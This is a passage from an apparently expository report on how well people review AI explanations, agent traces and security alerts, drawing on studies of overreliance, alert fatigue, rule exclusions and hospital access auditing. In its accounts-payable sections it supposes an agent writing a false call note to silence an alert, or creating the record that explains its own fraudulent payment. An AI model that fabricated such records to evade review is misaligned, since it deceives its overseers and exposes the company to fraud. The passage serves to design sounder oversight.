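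On the book reviews, however, explanations made people about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on those reviews without help, and more people reported ignoring its advice. An officer who already knows the call-back rule may be similarly hard to persuade to ignore it.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suspected that people seldom examine an AI's explanations and instead form a general opinion of whether the AI is any good. They tested cognitive forcing functions, which are prompts or delays that make people think before they accept an answer. In the experiment, 199 online workers looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI got this ingredient wrong in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately.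 Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see them.

| Meals where the AI was wrong | Accepted the AI's ingredient | Picked the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Forced to think first | 48% | 27% |

Forcing people to think helped on meals where the AI was wrong, but they still did much worse on those meals than people who had no AI. Accuracy over all the meals was almost the same with forced thought (57%) as without it (56%), which implies that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% on meals where the AI was right.

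None of the three forcing designs clearly beat the others. On the full task, which included choosing a replacement, only people who enjoy demanding mental work improved significantly on the meals the AI got wrong, from 2% to 11%. Every group with an AI also saw explanations, so the experiment tested only when to show them, not whether they help.

### Pooled results from hundreds of experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People working with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. Explanations made no significant difference to either result.

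When people were better at the task than the AI, combining the two brought a gain of 0.46 over people alone. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with tests that used the same design for different tasks. At classifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. The likely reason is that people who know a task well also know when to overrule the AI. A compliance officer probably has this advantage with company rules but not with database fields.

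*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) partly revises this account. AI agents search for new experiments and update the analysis automatically, and the October 2026 version covers 420 papers, all on generative AI. The overall pattern is similar. People with an AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than the better of people alone or the AI alone. This time, however, the gains over people alone were larger in experiments where the AI gave explanations than in those where it didn't (*p* = 0.002).

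This supports explanations less than it appears to, because people's scores rise whenever they accept more advice from an AI that is better than they are, whether or not they catch its mistakes. The new analysis links explanations to people with AI outperforming people alone, but reports no such link with outperforming the better of people alone and the AI alone. The analysis is also exploratory, so the experiments with explanations may have differed from those without them in other ways. Results on both measures were better when people and the AI handled different parts of a task.

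### People with and without AI training

*The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared how two groups understood explanations: 96 US students on an AI course and 83 online workers with no knowledge of programming or AI. Both groups were aged 25 or younger and had similar levels of education. They watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and lava to fetch supplies. The robots made identical moves, sometimes successfully and sometimes not, and differed only in their commentary. One gave reasons in ordinary language, one announced each move ("I will move right"), and one displayed unlabelled numbers. Nobody told the participants that these numbers were the software's ratings of the possible moves.

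Participants then ranked the robots on qualities such as intelligence and how understandable they were. The robots made identical moves, so there was no basis for ranking one as more competent than another. The robot that gave reasons ranked highest overall, but both groups also read too much into the numbers. The AI students found the robot with numbers harder to understand than the one that announced its moves, yet ranked it as more intelligent. Many believed they could use the numbers to debug it, although the numbers couldn't show why the software preferred a move. Some of the untrained workers were impressed because they couldn't understand the numbers, and one "deemed it to be intelligent" for that reason.

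The untrained workers also inferred more from the plain announcements than the students did. When the robot announced a move to the right and then moved right, they took the match as a sign that it was working properly. An officer could easily make the same mistake with a trace. If the agent writes that it will pay invoice 2291 and the next line records the payment, the two lines match, but the money may still have gone to a fraudster. An engineer is more likely to be reassured by technical detail, assuming it would reveal any fault.

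Ehsan and colleagues measured participants' impressions and didn't ask them to find errors, so the study can't show which group would catch more errors. The groups also differed in more than AI training, since one consisted of university students and the other of paid online workers. Still, the study gives little reason to think that an AI course keeps people from trusting a machine on superficial grounds.

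### Fraud analysts on real transactions

The evidence closest to compliance work comes from a large online retailer. Software gives every purchase a fraud score, approves most low-scoring purchases, rejects high-scoring ones, and sends uncertain ones to human analysts. *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), by Jesus and colleagues, tested whether feature weights helped three professional analysts judge these uncertain purchases. Seeing the score alone made the analysts faster but less accurate, and adding the weights restored much of the lost accuracy.

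Amarasinghe and colleagues, who included Jesus, thought that this encouraging result might have come from the experiment's setup. Half of the purchases were fraudulent, compared with about 15% of those that analysts normally review. The analysts could not escalate a case, and every mistake counted equally. The new experiment corrected these three problems, using the same three analysts and the same kind of purchases, with 500 purchases for each condition. It also included two sham explanations, one with randomly chosen inputs and one with irrelevant inputs such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

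| What analysts saw | Frauds caught | Honest purchases rejected | Revenue lost to mistakes | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 49% | 19% | 9.5% | 79 seconds |
| Details and score | 49% | 12% | 8.9% | 51 seconds |
| Score and SHAP weights | 38% | 11% | 9.7% | 67 seconds |
| Score and TreeInterpreter weights | 41% | 12% | 10.0% | 66 seconds |
| Score and LIME weights | 39% | 8% | 11.6% | 58 seconds |
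| Score and random inputs | 39% | 10% | 9.0% | 56 seconds |
| Score and irrelevant inputs | 30% | 10% | 9.7% | 62 seconds |

Genuine explanations made the analysts slower but made no statistically clear difference to the frauds caught, the honest purchases rejected or the revenue lost. Detection fell from 49% to around 40%, though this may be due to chance because each condition had only about 75 frauds. The genuine weights did no better than the sham ones.

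The score alone was more useful, mainly because it reduced false alarms. Fewer false alarms hardly affected the revenue lost, because the calculation treated a missed fraud as nearly four times as costly as wrongly rejecting a purchase of the same value. The times appear to include ten extra minutes for each purchase that an analyst escalated. If so, most of the 28 seconds saved by the score came from fewer escalations (2.2% of purchases, down from 5.9%) rather than faster reading.

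Explanations also made the analysts more confident. They were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, and 27% to 36% with genuine weights. Some displays of agent traces have likewise raised confidence without raising accuracy. The analysts noticed something wrong with the sham explanations and rated their own confidence and the quality of the information lower, but they didn't escalate more often. A company that chooses software by asking its officers whether the explanations helped could easily choose the wrong product.

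The experiment had only three analysts, so it can't show how others would perform. The analysts also saw the conditions in a fixed order (the details alone, then the score, then the explanations), so practice or fatigue may have affected the later results. They seem to have become better at ignoring explanations over time. In interviews, they said the weights pointed them to parts of the data, but they wanted to know how the highlighted inputs related to past decisions. They also wanted the screen to show the relevant details prominently so that they didn't have to scan everything.

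### Judging an answer from the model's written reasoning

Reasoning models write out steps before they answer, and the text reads like a person thinking aloud. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which steps influenced later ones. They took solutions to school mathematics problems by two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, removed one sentence at a time, and had the model rewrite a later sentence. If its meaning changed, the removed sentence had influenced it. Then 80 university graduates answered 50 questions, each time picking the only one of four earlier sentences that had influenced a later one.

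Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best participant scored 48%. A scientific background, familiarity with reasoning text and more time on a question made no measurable difference. On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants agreed on an answer, but that answer was right only 40% of the time. Agreement between two reviewers about why a model did something is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

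One example shows why the task was so hard. In a problem about a runner who does 60-metre sprints, the model writes, "Each sprint is 60 meters." This sentence depended on an earlier one, "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model began its calculation differently. A reader would naturally pick an earlier sentence that gives the distance, but removing that sentence changed nothing, presumably because the model could still find the figure in the problem itself.

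The experiment shows that people are bad at working out from the text why a model wrote what it did. It doesn't show that they can't find errors in written reasoning, because the models had solved every problem correctly, and someone could understand the mathematics perfectly and still fail the test. An officer who reports that the agent changed Norvale's account because it misread the bank field is making the same kind of inference about a model's reasons, and should treat it as a guess.

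Even obviously flawed reasoning doesn't reliably indicate a wrong answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) used artificial mathematics problems for which software could check every step. Models trained on reasoning from unrelated problems never produced a valid chain of steps, yet they correctly answered 82% of problems of familiar kinds. On problems harder than those in training, correct answers and valid reasoning diverged further. The models were specially trained and no people read their output, so the figures don't transfer to commercial agents. But reviewers still have to check what an agent did, whether its reasoning looks nonsensical or flawless.

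Tidier reasoning is easier to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), 100 online participants rated how well they understood different kinds of reasoning text. DeepSeek-R1's raw output averaged 3.46, while summaries, explanations written afterwards and verifiably correct steps all averaged between 4.27 and 4.56. The participants did not have to find errors, and the fraud analysts' confidence rose without their results improving, so a high clarity rating is poor evidence that a reviewer will catch more errors.

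### When checking is cheaper than redoing the work

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who also worked on the Bansal experiments, proposed a reason for these disappointing results in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023). They argued that an explanation improves decisions only if it lets the person verify the answer. Even a clear account of how the AI reached its answer often doesn't make that possible.

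*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, reports five studies in which a total of 731 participants worked on mazes with an AI's help. When an AI only names the exit, a person has to solve the maze to check the answer, but when it also draws the route, the person can just check whether the line crosses a wall. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to check. Larger rewards for correct answers also reduced it. Vasconcelos and colleagues concluded that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, rather than simply trusting machines by instinct.

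A simplified version of this calculation shows why rare faults make the problem worse. If *p* is the chance that a run is faulty, *G* the value of catching the fault, and *C* the cost of the check, then checking is worthwhile when

*p* × *G* > *C*

At a fault rate of 0.2%, a 20-minute check that always works is worthwhile only if catching a fault is worth more than 10,000 minutes, or 167 hours, of the reviewer's time. If the explanation cuts the check to 30 seconds, the figure falls to about four hours. For the company, catching a fraudulent payment of €48,200 easily justifies either check. The officer, who has a queue to clear and gets no share of the money saved, may not think the check is worth the time.

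The fraud experiment fits this account. Feature weights showed the analysts which details had raised the score but not whether the cardholder had made the purchase, and the analysts might still have to contact the customer to find out. The beer reviews also fit, since a review takes about 17 seconds to judge and highlighting the words that most influenced the AI hardly shortens a proper check. The law questions took about a minute each, but a reviewer given a two-sentence argument for one answer still has to compare that answer with the others.

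The meal results are harder to reconcile with this idea. The explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, and the AI's mistakes came from failing to recognise the main one, so people could find the error by comparing a short list with a photograph. Many participants must have been capable of this, since about half of those without an AI picked the right ingredient on these meals. Yet people who were shown the list immediately accepted the wrong ingredient 64% of the time. The apartment formula was also quick to check, but people missed its mistake until a notice pointed out the unusual number of bathrooms. An explanation that is easy to check therefore seems to help only if something also prompts people to check it.

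In the accounts-payable case, showing a phone record next to the change of bank details would spare the officer some checking, because an officer could read it in seconds. A blank space in its place would prompt the officer to check further. The record has to come from a log that the agent cannot edit. Another paragraph of reasoning from the agent wouldn't spare the officer any checking.

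## Alert overload in working security teams

A single 30-second check takes little effort, but security analysts face a queue of them every day for years. The false-alarm experiment was too short to show how this affects people. Interviews and operational records from working teams cover longer periods. In interviews, analysts can describe what wears them down. Operational records show how many alerts and known attacks there were, but not why an analyst closed an alert. Both sources undercount missed attacks, because an attack that nobody has discovered appears in neither.

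Even after a known breach, it can be hard to say why nobody acted on the alerts. In 2013, detection software at the US retailer Target spotted the malware that thieves were using to steal card data. A security team in Bangalore passed the alarm to the main team in Minneapolis, which took no action. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) suggests that staff may have doubted the alarm because false ones were so common. *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) describes the same breach but says the reasons for the inaction are unknown.

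### What the "99%" refers to

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 people who worked in security operations centres, then interviewed 21 analysts, engineers and managers from seven centres, mostly in the UK. Five of the seven were outsourced centres, which monitor other organisations' networks for a fee. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools often produced false positives (alerts about events that are not threats), and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming.

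The 99% in the paper's title comes from a lead analyst at an outsourced centre, who said, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives." This was an estimate, and others varied widely. One survey respondent said that one in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, while another said 50 in 200.

In the interviews, "false positive" also covered both false alarms and benign triggers. In a false alarm, the software reports a security event that didn't happen. In a benign trigger, the software correctly finds what its rule describes, but the cause is harmless. One manager's example of a benign trigger was a rule that correctly detects outdated versions of Java. Many companies knowingly run old versions, so the rule produces many alerts that nobody intends to act on. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most of the 99% were benign triggers.

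The two problems need different remedies. Suppose a company sets an alert for every run in which its accounts-payable agent changes a supplier's bank details. If the alert also fires when the agent only opens the supplier's file, that is a false alarm, and an engineer can correct the rule. If it fires when the agent updates the details because Norvale has moved banks, and a clerk has confirmed the move by phone, the rule is working, and rewriting it won't help unless the software also has access to the phone record. The run is sound in both cases, so both add to the false-alarm rate as defined earlier.

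Recognising a benign trigger often depends on knowing the business. One team investigated heavy traffic from a customer to another company before finding out that the customer had just bought that company. An analyst elsewhere learned to check customers' working hours after being misled by a network that went quiet on Fridays. In a third case, a burst of unusual traffic came from a new security tool that colleagues had installed without telling anyone. Compliance officers may have an advantage in cases like the first two, but they would have none in cases like the third.

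### Four years of alerts at one centre

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, measured what interviewees could only estimate. They obtained 115.6 million network alerts from a US supercomputing centre, covering April 2018 to July 2022, with a gap of a few months in 2020. They also had the centre's reports on 227 successful attacks since 2002, but only 11 of those attacks happened while the alerts were being collected.

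For the last 20 months of the data, they sorted all 14.4 million alerts by cause:

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attempt at an attack | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unexplained | 3,422,763 | 24% |

Ndichu and colleagues cite the 0.01% of alerts that came from successful attacks as evidence of the base-rate problem. But those 1,114 alerts came from only three attacks, and one attack produced 1,101 of them. In that attack, an intruder entered a database server through an account with no password and used the server to scan other machines. Without the alerts from that attack, about one alert in a million would have come from a successful attack.

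The share of "false" alerts at this centre depends almost entirely on the definition. It is 99.99% if only successful attacks count as true alerts, and about 73% if failed attempts count too. If a false alert means only that the software was mistaken, the share is at most the unexplained 24%.

Sorting the alerts took a lot of local knowledge. Yang and colleagues worked through each category with two of the centre's analysts and still couldn't explain nearly a quarter of the alerts, which may include attacks the team missed. The most persistent "attacker" in the records, active on 573 days, was a test program that a security team member had set up but not documented.

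Even after software had dealt with 45% of the alerts automatically, about 13,800 a day remained for a team of nine. If all nine had spent eight hours every day on nothing but alerts, they would have had about 19 seconds for each. Participants in Layman and Roden's experiment worked at roughly this pace, but for only 50 alarms. Yang and colleagues don't report how many alerts the analysts opened, so the data can't show whether the analysts' judgement declined.

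The records show that discovery depended on staffing. More attacks began outside working hours than during them, but the team discovered most attacks during working hours, with a peak between 8 and 10 a.m. The centre operates around the clock with fewer people at night. In the database attack, the first alert came at 3:44 a.m. and an analyst cut off the server at 7:11. The delay could reflect tiredness, too few people or a long queue, but the records don't show which.

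Four of the 11 attacks raised no relevant network alert, so reviewing alerts more carefully would not have caught them. The intruders had mostly used real users' accounts for activity that looked fairly ordinary from outside, such as copying a few documents or sending some phishing emails. Account owners noticed two of these attacks, and other people or tools found the other two.

### Why another study found less trouble

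Kokulu and colleagues interviewed ten managers and eight analysts, and 15 of the 18 said that false positives were not a major issue. The paper's introduction says that nobody considered them a major issue, but its table implies that one analyst and two managers did. The most common complaint was that teams couldn't see the whole network they were supposed to protect. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) cites the two interview studies as support for opposite worries, that detection rules cover too little and that they match too much.

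Different definitions may explain some of the disagreement. Kokulu and colleagues define a false positive as legitimate activity that a system marks as malicious. Taken literally, this includes benign triggers, but the interviewees may have thought only of software errors. An analyst with a thousand correct alerts about old Java could then say that false positives were not a major problem. The paper doesn't report how each person understood the term.

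The questions also differed. Alahmadi and colleagues asked in their survey whether false positives were frequent, while Kokulu and colleagues report whether people saw them as a major issue. Frequent false positives may not be a major issue for a team that handles them well. All of Kokulu's interviewees corrected noisy alerts by hand as they came up, and one manager said the team was "pretty good" at it.

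The type of centre probably matters as well. Thirteen of Kokulu's 18 interviewees worked for the organisation they protected. Such teams can often adjust the rules themselves and ask a colleague what a strange machine is for, while outsourced teams depend on what the customer tells them. Outsourced teams also have a reason to report too much, because a missed attack may lead to a fine or make them look incompetent. In the study by Alahmadi and colleagues, all five people listed as complaining that intrusion detection produced mostly false alarms worked at outsourced centres, although an analyst at an in-house centre also called false positives tedious.

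Having more managers in the sample doesn't seem to explain Kokulu's result. Managers might underrate a problem that their analysts face, but the analysts were no more likely to raise it. Each study had too few people for any of these explanations to be certain. The two worries are also compatible, since the supercomputing centre had both millions of irrelevant alerts and attacks that triggered no alerts.

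### Exclusions that nobody removes

Security teams usually respond to a noisy rule by adding an exclusion, which stops the software from raising the alert in some harmless situation. One manager in Kokulu's study said that exclusions could eliminate every false positive, but that the team would then miss some real incidents.

*The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) tracked these exclusions over nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules that many organisations use. Its maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years.

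Exclusions that weakened the collection's only rule for a particular attack method were removed about as often as other exclusions, with 63 of 71 still in place. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest, but didn't test, that exclusions last because people reconsider a rule when it fires, and an exclusion removes the alerts that would have made them reconsider it. Many exclusions may also have lasted because they were still correct, and the study couldn't tell whether the excluded activity was harmless.

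One rule shows how an exclusion can hide an attack. The rule detects programs that load a Windows component used in making backup copies, which ransomware also loads just before it encrypts a victim's files. Its exclusions originally named individual programs, but in October 2022 a maintainer excluded everything in the "Program Files" folders. The rule includes a comment instructing users to replace this with the exact applications they know to be safe, but anyone who copies the rule without reading the comment gets the broad exclusion, which was still there three and a half years later. An attacker would need extra privileges to put a program in those folders, but about 64% of the file-path exclusions in the collection require no such privileges, and for many of them the attacker only has to give a file the right name.

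The collection is not a working security centre, and its maintainers respond to reports from many organisations at once. But the same thing could easily happen with agents. Suppose officers get tired of alerts about changes to bank details, and the company excludes runs that contain a call note. An agent that can write call notes could then silence the alert by writing "supplier phoned, details confirmed", even if nobody phoned. An exclusion that relies on the telephone system's log would be much safer. The company could also give every exclusion an expiry date, as Dhananjeyan and Kumaran propose, and have someone read a sample of the excluded runs before renewing it.

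Combining alerts can also remove useful information. The supercomputing centre's software replaced many alerts about one attacker's scans with a single summary that left out which machines were scanned. Yang and colleagues could at first identify the target in only 52% of the alerts from the final 20 months. They recovered many more targets from the connection logs, but the centre deletes those logs after two years. A company that merges 200 similar agent alerts into one line should therefore keep a list of the runs that triggered them.

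### Ranking alerts by accumulated risk

Risk-based alerting keeps the existing detection rules but changes what analysts see. Each alert adds points to the user or machine it concerns, and an analyst is notified only when the total passes a threshold. A crashed PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outgoing traffic may each be harmless, but all three on one computer in a day could mean that malware is stealing data. Teams that adopted the method have reported large gains, and one team reported that its share of true alerts rose from 7% to 33%.

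Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested risk-based alerting on eight sets of alerts where they knew which alerts came from attacks. They scored individual alerts rather than users or machines, so that analysts could start at the top of the list and stop when they ran out of time. The score combined five signs of risk: the rule's severity level, many alerts close together, many different kinds of alert close together, rare alerts, and alerts that didn't follow a regular schedule.

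Their main measure was the probability that a randomly chosen attack alert would rank above a randomly chosen harmless one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The combined score averaged 0.92, compared with 0.72 for severity alone. To avoid overstating the method's performance, they tested it on each set with weights derived from the other seven. The best single sign was a variety of alerts within an hour, at 0.87.

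Rarity on its own did no better than chance. Yang and colleagues found that rare combinations of alerts distinguished the three attacks they examined, but their rarity score added up the different kinds of alert on a machine, so it also measured variety.

Uetz and colleagues give two examples of what happens if analysts have time for only the top tenth of the list:

| Set of alerts | Attack alerts | In the top tenth by combined score | In the top tenth by severity |
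|---|---|---|---|
| Network alerts from a simulated company | 44 of 9,186 | 43 | 28.6 on average |
| Windows alerts from another simulated company | 51 of 1,819 | 50 | 7.7 on average |

These results are impressive, but analysts would still have to reject many harmless alerts. In the first example, the top tenth is about 919 alerts, so fewer than 5% of them come from the attack. In the second, about 27% do.

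The tests were also easier than real work in some ways. Seven of the eight sets came from simulated networks, and the eighth combined a real company's activity with a simulated attack. Even the set with the smallest share of attack alerts had about 60 times the share seen at the supercomputing centre. Uetz and colleagues left out one further set because only two of its 130,000 alerts came from an attack, too few for a stable result, although attacks that rare are closer to what real teams face. No analysts took part, so the study can't show whether the ranking reduces fatigue.

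The best version of the score also uses alerts that come shortly afterwards, which delays the ranking by about half an hour. Using only earlier alerts avoids the delay but lowers the average to 0.75. Half an hour may be acceptable when an attack unfolds over days, but it could be too long when an agent is about to send a payment.

The bigger risk is that a serious fault may leave only one trace. In one attack at the supercomputing centre, someone used an internal account to mine cryptocurrency. This raised only one relevant alert among that day's 24,921, so a score based on the number or variety of alerts would have had little to count. The team caught it because they had written a rule for that behaviour after an earlier incident. A skipped call-back is similar, because the agent changes one account number and pays one invoice while everything else in the run looks normal. If a single fault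 could cost €48,200, the company should send its alert straight to a reviewer, whatever the total score.

### A breach with an alert in the first ten minutes

The data breach at Capita, a British outsourcing company, shows that a good alert is not enough. According to the ICO, the UK data-protection regulator, Capita's software raised a high-priority alert within ten minutes of the breach (*Capita fined 14m for data breach affecting over 6m people*, 2025). The company's target was to respond within one hour, but it took 58 hours. The ICO found that the security operations centre was understaffed and had been missing its targets for at least six months.

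The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *UK's ICO issues a 14 million fine for poor data security*, adds that the centre often had one analyst per shift. It also reports the regulator's view that isolating the infected device within four hours would probably have prevented the data theft and the ransomware that followed.

The Capita case is clear evidence of harm from a slow response, but not of alert fatigue in the strict sense. Neither account describes an analyst dismissing the alert out of weariness. The ICO also blamed weak controls on administrators' accounts, which let the attacker move through the network. Capita had left these controls unfixed after at least three warnings. Better ranking would hardly have helped, because the alert already had high priority and Capita needed enough people to act on it.

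Adding a first layer of reviewers doesn't guarantee a response either. At the US printing company R.R. Donnelley, an outside contractor screened alerts and decided which to pass on. According to the law firm Patterson Belknap, the US markets regulator alleged that the contractor failed to pass on at least 20 alerts linked to a 2021 ransomware attack. Donnelley's own staff reviewed the alerts they received but left the infected machines connected.

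### What carries over to reviewing agents

These studies covered security staff, most of whom had technical training. Their alert counts are a poor guide to an agent's fault rate. Many of the alerts at the supercomputing centre came from strangers constantly scanning a public network, whereas an accounts-payable agent mostly handles ordinary invoices. A company therefore has to estimate the fault rate for its own agents.

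Benign triggers will probably also be common in alerts about agents, because the actions most worth an alert are often routine. For example, suppliers change banks, and employees ask agents to delete files. Officers will spend much of their time confirming that a correct alert has a harmless cause, and they can do this quickly only if someone tells them about changes. If engineers give the agent a new tool, the officers should know before the alerts start to look different.

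With agents, the company can also make the payment system hold any payment to a newly changed account until a person has dealt with the alert. This kind of safeguard is harder to apply to an attack on a network. If the only officer on duty is busy for 58 hours, the supplier gets paid late, but the money doesn't go to a fraudster. The officer still has to check each payment properly, and may feel pressure to approve payments without checking as more of them are delayed.

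Holds and alerts won't catch a fault that nobody wrote a rule for. At the supercomputing centre, account owners reported two of the attacks that raised no relevant alert. The equivalent in accounts payable is a supplier who phones to ask where the money is. If the clerk who takes the call corrects the payment without telling the reviewers, they will still believe they caught every fault that month.

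## Compliance staff who already review access logs and transaction alerts

According to *Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011), hospitals usually investigated complaints and monitored the records of famous patients to find employees who had read medical records without a good reason.

Privacy officers have one of the existing jobs closest to checking agents. They read records made by software and decide whether each action was proper, and they don't need machine-learning training to do it. Bank staff who review money-laundering alerts and auditors who check colleagues' files do comparable work. Research on privacy officers and bank staff mostly covers their workload and software. Only the audit experiments counted how many planted faults reviewers found, and no one in these studies read an agent's trace.

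### A duty to review, in no fixed amount

The security rule of HIPAA, the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, requires hospitals to "regularly review records of information system activity", such as audit logs and access reports (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021). According to guidance from the US health department (HHS, 2017), the rule doesn't specify what a log should contain or how often someone should review it. Each hospital decides based on its own risks and equipment.

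Hospitals need this review because they let staff open many more records than their work requires. Locking a doctor out in an emergency could harm a patient. Fabbri and LeFevre also note that residents and medical students may change departments as often as once a week, so a precise list of permissions would soon be out of date. Similarly, a company may give an agent broad permissions because nobody can list in advance everything that a task like "clear the supplier inbox" will involve.

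Nobody could read these access logs in full. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Don't Access That Medical Record If You Don't Have To* (2018) reports that its monitoring software analysed more than 30 million accesses a day. An officer who judged one every ten seconds would get through 2,880 in an eight-hour day, so the hospital would need more than 10,000 officers to review them all. Instead, the software sent the privacy office 20 to 40 cases a month, or about one a day.

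The office found 237 violations in two and a half years. If it handled 20 to 40 cases a month throughout, it investigated between 600 and 1,200 cases, and between 20% and 40% of them were violations. That precision is about the same as in the invented month after a filter had screened the runs.

The number of violations the software missed is unknown, and a random sample would hardly help. If it missed nine for every one it found, there would be about 2,100 undetected violations among some 27 billion accesses. Counting each violation as a single access, the hospital would have to sample nearly 40 million accesses for a 95% chance of including one. Planting known violations would measure the miss rate with far less work.

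UNC Health's *Auditing Access to Electronic Medical Record* describes software that joins the access log to personnel data to flag employees who open the record of a co-worker, relative or neighbour. The privacy office follows up every alert, with help from the employee's supervisor and the personnel department if necessary. If the access had a work-related purpose, the case ends.

An officer can settle such a case without knowing how the record system works. If a nurse opened a colleague's record, the officer needs to find out whether the nurse was involved in the colleague's care, and the supervisor probably knows. Many of these alerts must be benign, because hospital staff fall ill too and their colleagues may treat them. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Auditing Rules for Electronic Health Record Systems* (2018) notes that rules about relatives and co-workers seem logical, but that little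 scientific research had tested whether they find improper behaviour.

### Finding a reason for each access

Fabbri and LeFevre's software looks for the reason behind each access, so that officers can concentrate on those for which it finds none. It uses the hospital's database, which usually records why somebody needed a patient's file. For example, if Dr Dave opens Alice's record, the appointments table may list Alice as his patient that day.

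The reason has to connect the patient to the particular employee. Alice's appointment with Dr Mike doesn't explain why Dr Dave opened her record, unless the database also shows that the two doctors work together. The system has four steps:

1. The software starts from the patient in a log entry and follows links through tables of appointments, visits, documents and medical orders, looking for a chain that leads back to the employee.
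2. It turns each kind of chain into a template, such as "[patient] had an appointment with [employee] on [date]". It keeps templates that explain at least 1% of the accesses it learns from.
3. An administrator reads the templates and approves those that make sense as reasons.
4. The software applies the approved templates to the log. It gives a one-sentence reason for each access it can explain and leaves the rest for possible investigation.

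The third step is a good use of a non-specialist's time. The software produced 277 templates from six days of accesses, which one person could read in a day or two. A privacy officer who can't read the database query behind a template can still judge whether "had an appointment with" is a good reason to open a file.

The database had a large gap, because it recorded appointments with doctors but not with the nurses who assisted them. Fabbri and LeFevre filled it by working out from the log who worked with whom. For any two employees, the strength of the link is

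link = Σ 1/*n*²

where the sum covers every patient whose record both of them opened, and *n* is the number of employees who opened that patient's record. Two people who are the only ones to share a patient add 1/4 to their link. If 100 employees open a celebrity's record, each pair adds only 1/10,000, so a crowd of curious staff doesn't look like a medical team. The software then sorted strongly linked employees into groups. One group clearly matched the cancer centre. Another matched psychiatric care and included medical students who were training there that week.

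They tested the system on a week of real data from the University of Michigan's hospitals, with about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 employees.

| Accesses | Reasons the software could use | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| All, whole week | Appointment, visit or document involving the same employee, or an earlier access by that employee | 90% |
| First time an employee opened a patient's record, whole week | Appointment, visit or document involving the same employee | 11% |
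| All, seventh day | The same reasons and earlier accesses, plus work groups | Over 94% |
| First time, seventh day | All templates the software found, including medical orders and work groups | About 73% |

The 94% figure depends heavily on repeat accesses, which made up most of the log. First accesses are harder to explain and matter more, because improper interest in a patient begins with them. Some of the gap arose because the data left out appointments outside the period.

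Filtering out 94% of accesses would still leave nearly 39,000 a day at Michigan's volume. Many of the unexplained accesses were probably innocent, since the departments with the most included anaesthesiology and a team of nurses who help with intravenous lines all over the hospital, often without an appointment or order in their name. Internet2's *Analysis and Tools for Auditing Insider Accesses* (2017), a workshop slide promoting Fabbri's later commercial version, advertises filtering of 95% to 99%. At 99%, Michigan would still have about 6,400 unexplained accesses a day, so the commercial version's other feature, ranking accesses by how suspicious they are, matters at least as much.

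### Improper accesses with plausible reasons

The system misses improper accesses that fit an explanation it accepts. The most obvious example is the template that accepts an earlier access as an explanation. If an employee looks up a neighbour on Monday and nobody investigates, the system will treat Monday's lookup as the explanation for another one on Tuesday.

Work groups create a similar problem. If a nurse opens the record of a famous patient on the same ward out of curiosity, the software will find that the nurse works with the patient's doctor. The access will then look like ordinary teamwork, even if the nurse has no part in the patient's care.

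Fabbri and LeFevre did test for false explanations, but with fake accesses that paired random employees with random patients. Only about 0.03% of all possible pairs appeared in the real log, so an employee in a random pair would seldom have a reason to open the patient's record. When the software used broad work groups and data on appointments, visits and documents, more than 90% of the accesses it explained were real. But employees who snoop look up people they know or have heard of, some of whom will be patients of their own department. The test therefore can't show how many real violations the software would wrongly explain as legitimate.

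Adding more data made the problem worse. When the software could also use laboratory, medication and radiology orders, the share of explained accesses that were real fell to 66% for the same groups, and the rest were random fakes. Each new data source saves officers work but also leads the software to explain more improper accesses.

The accounts-payable run shows how an agent could create the record that explains its own action. Suppose the company's software treats a payment as explained if the money went to the account on file. The €48,200 payment would pass, because the agent had just put the fraudster's account on file. The account change might also pass if an email that appears to come from the supplier counts as a reason, even though the fraudster wrote it. As with alert exclusions, a reason is safe to accept only if it comes from a record that the agent can't write, and in this case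 outsiders mustn't be able to write it either. Even the hospital system didn't fully meet this standard, because a document written by a doctor could explain that doctor's own access.

### Learning from officers' verdicts

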